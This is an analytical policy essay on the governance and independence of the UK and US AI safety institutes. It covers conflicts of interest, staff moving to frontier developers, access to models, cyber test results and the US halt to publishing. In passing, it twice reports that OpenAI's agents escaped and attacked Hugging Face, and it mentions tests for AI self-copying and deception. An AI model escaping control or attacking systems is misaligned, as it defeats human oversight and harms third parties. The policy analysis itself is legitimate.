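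These terms applied from June 2023, but the department did not publish the declaration until 18 October 2024, according to its page *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), so outsiders had to judge him without it for 16 months. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign report, noted that a government press release had mentioned conflicts only for Hogarth, and asked about the other members and how the government had chosen them. Its first finding concerned Christiano's ties to OpenAI. The restrictions on Hogarth's investments turned out to be strict, but The Citizens were right to ask for more openness, and earlier publication would have helped him as well as his critics.

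The taskforce's employees came under the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When they leave, the standard business appointment rules apply, so they may need clearance before taking an outside job, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues. The progress reports include no individual terms for Irving or Leung, and no information on whether either still held shares in a former employer or had to stay out of tests on that employer's models. A short public notice for each senior recruit would cover both points without revealing anything about the tests.

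### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The best-documented move from the institute's circle to a frontier developer is Matt Clifford's. Clifford, an investor, was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and represented Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in preparations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic managing international affairs and at first planned to keep his post at ARIA.

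Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced on 7 September that he would resign from ARIA (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The government asked him to stay while it looked for a successor, and he agreed to remain until 6 November, with safeguards.

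Two parliamentary committees pursued the matter. Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised it in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), along with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its conflict assessments and say whether it would review the rules on moves from senior public posts to technology companies.

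Clifford had already accepted some restrictions on his investments. Under terms published by the UK government, he had to stay out of all public procurement decisions during his appointment and make reasonable efforts to sell his stake in Faculty. If the department's top civil servant ordered him to sell other shares, that official would decide whether he could keep any gain in their value. This was looser than Hogarth's arrangement, which ruled out such a gain in advance.

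He had helped to design Britain's approach to AI, and Anthropic hired him for a role in which government contacts are useful. Research on American lobbyists suggests that such contacts can be worth a good deal of money. But his move does not show that the institute treated Anthropic leniently. He was an adviser and did not run the institute's tests, and three years had passed since his appointment to the board. People also leave for organisations that want stricter rules, as Krueger did when he returned to advocacy.

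### The charge that "doomers" shaped Sunak's agenda

In 2023, Laurie Clarke's Politico investigation *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* led the criticism that people worried about extinction had too much influence on the prime minister. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, cites the investigation in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* to support its broader argument that fears about future catastrophe often drew attention away from the harm companies were already causing and from laws that could hold them to account.

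The taskforce's purpose changed in 2023. Ministers first announced its £100 million as money to help the country adopt safe AI. In September they renamed the taskforce to acknowledge its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", according to a statement to the UK Parliament. They cited AI systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The taskforce added in its first report that a neutral party had to develop the tests, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

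The shift towards risk fits Politico's charge. But when the government announced Hogarth's appointment in June, it already said that the taskforce would lead research on AI safety, so the researchers he hired later cannot have given ministers that idea. Advisers and company executives who spoke to Sunak earlier could have, and records of those conversations would be much better evidence than the staff list.

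The advisory board's membership suggests that this work also had support from national security officials. Two of its first seven members, Christiano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were prominent in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. Three others came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The remaining two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. Security officials have reason to worry about AI-assisted cyber-attacks and biological weapons even if they don't worry about human extinction.

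The taskforce also worked on present harms. It brought in Chowdhury to study AI's effects on society, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of social impact. For the Bletchley summit, it planned demonstrations of four kinds of risk, including societal harm and loss of human control. Chowdhury's departure weakened this work, but Summerfield took charge of research on societal impacts in 2024.

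### The research agenda before and after the renaming

The institute's change of name in February 2025 is a second test of the charge of ideological capture. If people worried about an AI takeover controlled the institute, one would expect them to have protected that subject when ministers asked for a new focus. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told Onwurah in a letter that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That October, a minister gave a similar list in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

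| Subject | February 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons | A main area of testing | Still a main area |
| Autonomous systems | Tests for self-copying, deception and the ability to create stronger AI | Still included |
| Crime | Not a separate area | Fraud, child sexual abuse and other criminal misuse |
| Effects on society | A separate area with its own research director | Absent from the ministers' short lists, but research on persuasion continued |
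| Safeguards | Tests of how well protections work | The institute still develops and tests ways to reduce risk |

Most of the agenda stayed the same, and the safety community's best-known concern remained part of it after the renaming and a change of government. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that many experts took the possible loss of control over advanced AI seriously, and described the institute's research on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face that July, research on autonomous systems was harder to dismiss as speculation, although an escape of this kind is very different from human extinction.

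Elected ministers added crime to the institute's remit. This does not fit the idea that believers in catastrophe controlled everything, because fraud and child abuse are present harms. But neither Kyle's letter nor the October list names discrimination in hiring, policing or lending, so researchers who work on those problems can still complain that the institute neglects them.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a different objection to the renaming. It criticised a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which AI Now saw as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that security weaknesses in frontier models make such use dangerous. On this view, the UK institute could end up helping companies sell to the armed forces, which would be a commercial form of capture. But a laboratory that tests those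 weaknesses might equally stop the armed forces from buying an unsafe system, and the partnership alone does not show which will happen.

### What it has published about OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the institute produced prominent findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would probably be reluctant to publish bad news about AI companies if their former employees were protecting them.

In April, ministers warned British businesses about Anthropic's new model, Mythos. According to the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable of cyber-attacks than any model it had previously assessed. The institute also estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight.

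On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest cyber test. The test simulates a company network with stronger security than earlier versions and no planted weakness. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the test, which the institute had spent five months building. Staff said the results should be "read as a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

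The tests had important limits because the institute turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the simulated network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The reply is relevant to how dangerous the product is, but it does not dispute what the model could do without those safeguards.

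Leung and Irving had both worked at OpenAI, so the December report is some evidence that past employment did not make the institute protect the company. Criticism of OpenAI's safeguards would have been stronger evidence, because a company has less reason to welcome a report that its protections failed than one that its model is dangerously capable. The latter can alarm regulators, but it also shows customers that the model is powerful.

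Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Outsiders could better judge the institute's independence from these findings if they knew which companies were involved, how serious the vulnerabilities were and whether the companies fixed them. The institute has good reason to keep some details secret, since describing an unfixed vulnerability could help an attacker. But it could still publish the number of serious vulnerabilities for each company and the share fixed before release. Figures for Google DeepMind would be especially useful, because Irving came to the institute from there.

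The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This finding weakens frontier developers' claim to a large lead, but they could use it to argue for restrictions on open models, which compete with their own.

Good test results do not necessarily protect the public either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained to the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her point is fair as a criticism of the system but weaker as evidence of capture, since the institute had no power to block Grok even if it knew about the problem.

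### How the institute gets access to models

The institute still has no legal power to demand unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and ministers have been slow to change this. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. In a Commons debate that December, an MP called for a stronger statutory remit and regretted that the session would have no AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

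Supporters say that the institute's expertise persuades companies to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was so trusted that no other body outside the United States got early access to Mythos. A Bloomberg columnist called it the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with the model. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These claims differ, so the safest conclusion is that its access was rare. Cavanaugh has a connection to the institute's network as a fellow at GovAI, a think tank that he and Camilleri count among the organisations that grew up around the institute.

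The history of access only partly supports the argument from expertise. When several companies promised the British government early access in June 2023, its technology department had a single frontier AI researcher, so technical skill cannot explain the promise. The government's political weight and the companies' wish to look responsible are better explanations. Personal ties also helped. After a trip to California, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had urged people they knew to join the taskforce and had used their "goodwill with company leaders" to promote its work.

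Despite the early promises, the institute was unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. *MPs on AI*, by Rowe, reports that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found this in 2024 and asked the government to name any company that had refused. Expertise may have mattered more later, when companies had seen what the testers could find, because a developer benefits when a skilled outsider discovers a weakness before criminals do.

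In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

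Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the request. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked large advances, including GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House reversed its position after 17 days. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who was by then the AI minister.

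Access is good evidence for the expertise argument because Britain would otherwise have had to rely on what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own models. The Astra results reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI. Few governments have anyone who could give their leader such results independently of the company.

The institute's dependence on developers for access to models also gives those companies leverage, because they can choose which models to share, when, and for how long. An institute that upsets a company may lose access to the company's next model, so its staff have a reason to be careful even if nobody threatens them. Former colleagues may find it easier to agree on access because they trust each other, but that trust also worries people who study cultural capture.

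One way to test for this is to check whether companies still give the institute access after it reports bad news about their models. The institute reported the danger from Mythos in April and still had early access to Anthropic's next model, Fable, by June. The September refusal is harder to interpret because the White House had intervened. Neither case shows what would happen if the institute publicly accused a company of releasing a model with inadequate safeguards. The terms of the access agreements would help answer that, particularly any right for the company to review, delay or cut a report.

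The institute also collaborates with the companies on research, and has expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind under a formal agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the government's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access. The initiative is separate from the institute and has £165 million in public money. This help fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying because it makes some projects much cheaper than others. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value.

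Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had received no confirmation for almost two months. MPs could question staff in private about recusals and how companies respond to bad results, though they cannot inspect secret test questions in public.

A legal right to test models would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. It might not have helped in September, though, because British law would have required American developers to hand over their models while their own government was asking them not to.

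## The US institute since 2025: dismissals, departures and less publication

The Trump administration's changes to the US institute have lasted much longer than the 17-day White House request that delayed British access to new models. Since early 2025 the institute has lost three directors, one of them within days, and has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models.

A government that had recruited from the AI safety community gave way to one whose officials attack it. Comparing the institute's work before and after this change gives only weak evidence of what the recruits had contributed, because resources, mission, leadership and politics all changed together, and AI models became much better at cyber-attacks over the same period. A drop in publication could be due to lost staff, the lack of a director, a new president's priorities or results too dangerous to publish.

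### A new mission

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. She joined Anthropic, where she led work on socially beneficial uses of its models. The institute had made its first testing agreement with Anthropic while she was in charge, so it is fair to ask whether the prospect of such a job affected her work, as it seems to affect some congressional aides. But people often leave when the government changes, and her later job is not evidence that she treated Anthropic leniently. Paul Christiano, another of the institute's early leaders, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is connected to another company whose models the institute tests.

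The same month, NIST, the institute's parent agency, planned layoffs that threatened the institute's remaining staff. Fortune (2025) suggested that deep cuts to the institute might fit the administration's policy of putting innovation first. At a summit in Paris shortly before, Vice President JD Vance had called for less AI regulation, and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on responsible AI. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs, so it is hard to say how much of the later change was due to a smaller team.

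Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name that June. Tech Policy Press found this unsurprising, given that the administration had seated technology executives at the front of the inauguration and its Republican allies had tried to stop states from making AI policy. On this reading, industry gained influence through the president's allies and didn't need recruits from the AI safety community.

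According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2025 that he expected the centre, in its new role, to produce standards that the industry could unite around. Companies could then "do all the evals that they ever imagined". This would have left much of the testing to the companies.

The institute kept testing. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list work with other agencies on national security tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. They also list expanding American "AI dominance" as an aim of NIST's computing laboratory. Critics of the institute's first leaders had associated the tests for weapons with fears of catastrophe, but these tests survived under officials who reject those fears. National security agencies had wanted such tests all along, so their survival is evidence that work on the subject never depended on the safety community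 alone.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the institute. He had most recently worked at Anthropic, and before that at OpenAI, where he did well-known research on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. He was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

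There are two accounts of what happened. The Commerce Department's appeared first, in the conservative Daily Signal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork for new employees. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note under the article, an earlier version had described Burns as leaving the institute, which implied that he had already started.

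The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign. According to MeriTalk's summary of the report, they removed him after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The department's statement is compatible with this account, because the department could have changed direction on White House orders. But the statement omits the reason, which is needed to judge the decision.

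There was a real conflict of interest. The institute had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, and that month Anthropic was limiting its new model, Mythos, to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. A director who had just left Anthropic would have had friends among the people who built the model, and a say in how rigorously the institute tested it. If he still owned Anthropic shares, he would also have had money at stake, but it is unclear from the reports whether he did.

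Recusal is the usual remedy for such a conflict. The federal impartiality rule that covered Christiano's tie to Anthropic's trust would normally have barred Burns from matters involving the company for a year. Burns could have sold any shares and let a deputy oversee tests of Anthropic's models. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving straight from Google DeepMind to lead research, and its first chair kept his post after selling his AI investments.

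The best argument against relying on recusal is that a narrow one would not have been enough. Burns might have had to recuse himself from all model evaluations, as Christiano did when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he could not then have run an institute whose main job is to evaluate models. But unlike Christiano, who has a current tie to OpenAI, Burns had left Anthropic, and his reasons to favour the company would have weakened with time.

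The timing suggests another motive. Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon about the use of its models in classified work had broken down earlier in the year. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and that the dispute reached the courts. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the company had refused to loosen its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic, or who distrusted anyone from it, had a reason other than fair testing to object to Burns.

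The administration was also inconsistent about Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos when Burns lost the job. This weakens the idea that officials regarded everything connected with Anthropic as a security threat, although they could use the company's product and still think its former employee should not test it.

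Two other facts help to narrow down the motive:

- Commerce officials must have known where Burns had worked when they chose him, since it was his most recent job. They apparently thought they could manage the conflict. If the Post is right, the objection came from the White House, which does not normally handle an agency's ethics arrangements.
- Christiano, who is far better known for predicting catastrophe, kept his job at the institute under Trump. He was an adviser and so less visible than a director, but his survival suggests that officials objected to Burns's link to Anthropic more than to the safety community as a whole.

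The administration also accepted industry ties in other AI posts. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the president's first senior advisers on AI, came from technology investment. The comparison is imperfect because they did not test models, but they had a good deal of influence over policy for an industry they had worked in.

On this evidence, a political objection to Anthropic is the more likely explanation. The department's records could show whether ethics lawyers proposed recusal terms and whether anyone rejected them. It would also help to know how the White House would have treated a candidate who had just left xAI or Google.

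The removal may have made recruitment harder. A researcher thinking of leaving a frontier developer for a government salary now has to consider that a dispute between that developer and the White House could end the new job within a week.

### Fall's three months and the vacancy

Fall had spent much of his career managing government science. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. He had no obvious conflict of interest involving an AI company, but neither outlet's account of his career mentions experience building or testing frontier models.

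Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, a department spokesman had called him "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without mentioning a time limit. The administration gave no reason for the resignation. The order to stop publishing had come six weeks earlier, but Fall has made no statement, so any connection between the two would be a guess.

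Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor in the following weeks. It had still not named one by 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, when the Associated Press published its investigation of the institute.

Straight Arrow News called Fall the third testing chief to leave in about a year, but the article names only Burns and Fall. Kelly left 17 months before Fall. Either way, the institute has had little continuity of leadership. A vacancy also affects its independence, because an acting director who must run all of NIST has less time to defend a small unit when another agency wants its work.

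### More testing, fewer public results

The institute's testing expanded before its publications stopped. In May 2026 it made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five, although the administration had initially promised to leave the industry alone.

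Mythos helps explain the change. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial sector, and his concern helped persuade the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to reopen contact with Anthropic. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two presidential directives in early June as a turn toward caution. The officials behind this turn were not known for ties to the AI safety community, and a dangerous model seems to have influenced them more than any expert placed in government did.

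The first directive, an executive order of 2 June, asked companies to give the government voluntary access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also created a second testing system, which works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities.
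2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA decides which models meet it and when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and also makes the final decision on which models meet it. Because the threshold is secret, that decision would be hard to challenge, whether by a company that thinks its model falls below the threshold or by a scientist who thinks a dangerous model has been missed.

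A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials responsible. The institute would continue to test models and share results within the government. People familiar with the matter said some officials believed the order gave a new group the work the institute was already doing.

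The Journal attributed the decision to concern that criminals or foreign states could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. It makes sense to keep some findings secret, but the institute could publish results without the methods, as the UK institute did with Mythos and two OpenAI models. The danger is a reason for officials to review each report, but it doesn't explain why they needed to stop all of them.

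Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should deal with serious security threats, but argued that open results help researchers and keep American companies competitive. He particularly valued the institute's findings on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because they could warn businesses away from unsafe systems.

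Budd's examples reveal a change in what the institute published:

| | 2024 | February 2025 to May 2026 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, then also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No reported change |
| Best-known public model assessments | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek models, in September 2025 and May 2026 | Officials ordered a pause |
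| Director | Kelly | None for part of the period, then Burns and Fall | Fall until July, then Raman as acting director |

In 2024, the institute and its British counterpart assessed American models before release. The institute's later assessments covered Chinese models that anyone could download. NDTV also mentions an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but gives no date. If the institute published it after 9 June, the pause was not complete.

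This pattern would benefit American developers, because the public could read about faults in their rivals' models but not in their own. It also has an innocent explanation, which is that the institute depends on American companies for early access and must protect their confidential information, but can download and test an open Chinese model without permission. Distinguishing favoritism from this explanation would require knowing whether officials or companies blocked reports the institute had written on American models.

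In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that the institute was not among the named participants. Its staff may contribute through the department, so its absence is only modest evidence that it had lost influence. Together with the classified tests, though, the absence suggests that security agencies were taking over work the institute might have expected to do.

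By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The reports still had not resumed in November, according to the Associated Press, so the pause had lasted five months.

### What $10 million a year can buy

The institute's allocation of $10 million a year is small for its duties. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, it would support 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Spent entirely on testing under the agreements with five companies, it would come to $2 million per company, leaving nothing for work on standards or Chinese models.

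The tests are also becoming more expensive. Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long series of steps without supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get this right and still make a serious mistake along the way, such as sending someone's passport details to the wrong website. To find such mistakes, testers have to inspect every step, which takes longer than checking a booking.

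The UK institute's budget is about eight times as large as the US institute's. That ratio overstates the difference in what the two governments spend on testing models, because the NSA and other American agencies also test them with their own money. The Associated Press does not give the US institute's budget for earlier years, so this comparison doesn't show whether the administration cut it.

A week before the pause on reports became public, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the institute. The request could have had several motives, as could techUK's support for the UK institute. OpenAI may have hoped, for example, that a trusted federal tester would make stricter laws seem less necessary. Whatever the motive, the request counts against the simplest commercial explanation for the institute's decline, that the largest developers wanted it gone.

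### The reporting line to the White House

The latest and least certain change concerns who the institute's leaders report to. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. The officials wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

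The Associated Press report relies on two anonymous sources, as did the story that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano. The AP gives a little more information about its sources, saying what kind of people they are and that they knew of conversations still under way. Neither AP source claimed that anyone in the White House had changed a test result. The report is decent evidence of closer supervision, but not of altered findings.

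Closer supervision could help the institute. Some people told the Associated Press that access to the president's circle might bring it more attention and money, which it badly needs. Test results are also of little use unless someone with power hears about them, as the UK prime minister did with the UK institute's findings on OpenAI's models.

The main problem is that the supervision is informal. When a law or published order sets out who supervises an agency, Congress can ask that official what instructions the agency received. An informal arrangement leaves it unclear who could have told the staff to delay a test or soften a report. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts who would serve the public. Her employer has received money from Horizon, but people who don't share the safety community's views can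 want this too.

### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

The administration's quarrel with effective altruism started well before September 2026. Roytburg (2025) reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Wealthy donors with ties to the movement do fund research and advocacy on AI risk, but this does not show that their spending caused the distrust, which can also come from fears about jobs or privacy. In July 2026 Sacks also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting as a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open competitors.

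The attacks multiplied after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning and Dario Amodei called for slower development. In mid-September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Hegseth's complaint seems to extend the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to the whole movement.

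President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. In a post quoted by Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he called the people behind them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said they worked for others, unnamed in the quoted passage, who did not have the country's best interests in mind.

Later that month, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Yáñez-Richards, citing Axios, writes that it called the movement alarmist, globalist, cult-like and opposed to the president's economic and nationalist agenda. AFP reported that it also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at the movement's work on animal welfare. Many effective altruists think animal suffering matters a great deal. That is a reason to disagree with them about ethics, but it has little bearing on whether a test of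 an AI model is accurate.

Forlini and her co-author interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it leads to laws. They note that the administration fears regulation would help China and a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The timing fits this interpretation, although officials may sincerely believe what they say about the movement. If the aim was to calm the public, the campaign had not worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The campaign may not have caused any of that concern, since OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked another company that summer.

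Effective altruists responded mostly by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that he saw the attention as a chance to do better. Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he pointed to donations of more than $2.6 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, which GiveWell estimates will save over 340,000 lives. This is a good reply to the claim that effective altruists care nothing for ordinary people, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that some of them have too much influence over AI policy.

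An Economist editorial, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, took a position between the two. It called the movement admirable but dangerous, and credited its members with predicting rapid progress in AI. It accepted that their reasoning can lead to odd conclusions, but criticised officials for attacking the people instead of the argument.

Forlini, Yáñez-Richards and AFP describe posts, speeches and a memo in their reports on the campaign, the latest from 9 November, but mention no rule or inquiry aimed at placed fellows or the institute's staff. Even without a written rule, officials could turn away candidates from a movement that the White House has attacked, and a fellow who fails to get an agency placement may never learn why. The campaign cannot explain Burns's removal or the halt to the institute's reports, because both came months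 earlier.

### Political control of findings

The US institute's experience suggests a danger that political leaders will control what technical staff can find or say. Critics of placement usually worry instead that an ideology or an industry will steer officials. Within a few months, the White House and its allies could apparently remove a director, move work to other agencies and stop publication. No one has shown that a placed fellow or recruited researcher has nearly that much power.

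Some political control of the institute is legitimate, because voters elect the president and not the institute's staff. A president who wants more tests for cyber-attacks and fewer for bias is setting priorities, which others can criticise and a later president can reverse. A president can also reasonably classify details that would help an attacker. Political control becomes a problem when leaders decide which findings the public sees based on whom those findings would embarrass.

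Officials can mislead people by publishing only some of their results, even if those results are accurate. Suppose testers get past an American model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts and a Chinese model's in 40. If officials publish only the Chinese result, a hospital choosing between the two may conclude that the American model is safe. Only someone who knew about the other test could correct the mistake. Nobody has shown that this happened at the institute, but its published assessments since 2025 and the later halt would make it hard to detect.

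Political control can also serve technology companies, one of the interests that critics of capture fear. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might mute findings to please these companies. The intelligence chief Jay Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, to which the president also appointed Michael. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, worried that the force would make decisions about model safety in secret, as a matter of national security, and push aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Researchers have complained that the AI safety community neglected those subjects, and the community's critics in government may neglect them too.

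Outside evaluators are a partial substitute. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promoted independent firms that test their companies' models, and a president cannot dismiss those firms' staff. But the companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them, so the evaluators are under commercial control instead of political control. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which would have a similar problem.

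Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the institute a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish, but its leaders would still answer to the president. To protect its findings, the law would also need to specify who can delay a report and for how long, and require the institute to give Congress a list of completed tests, including those whose results remain classified.
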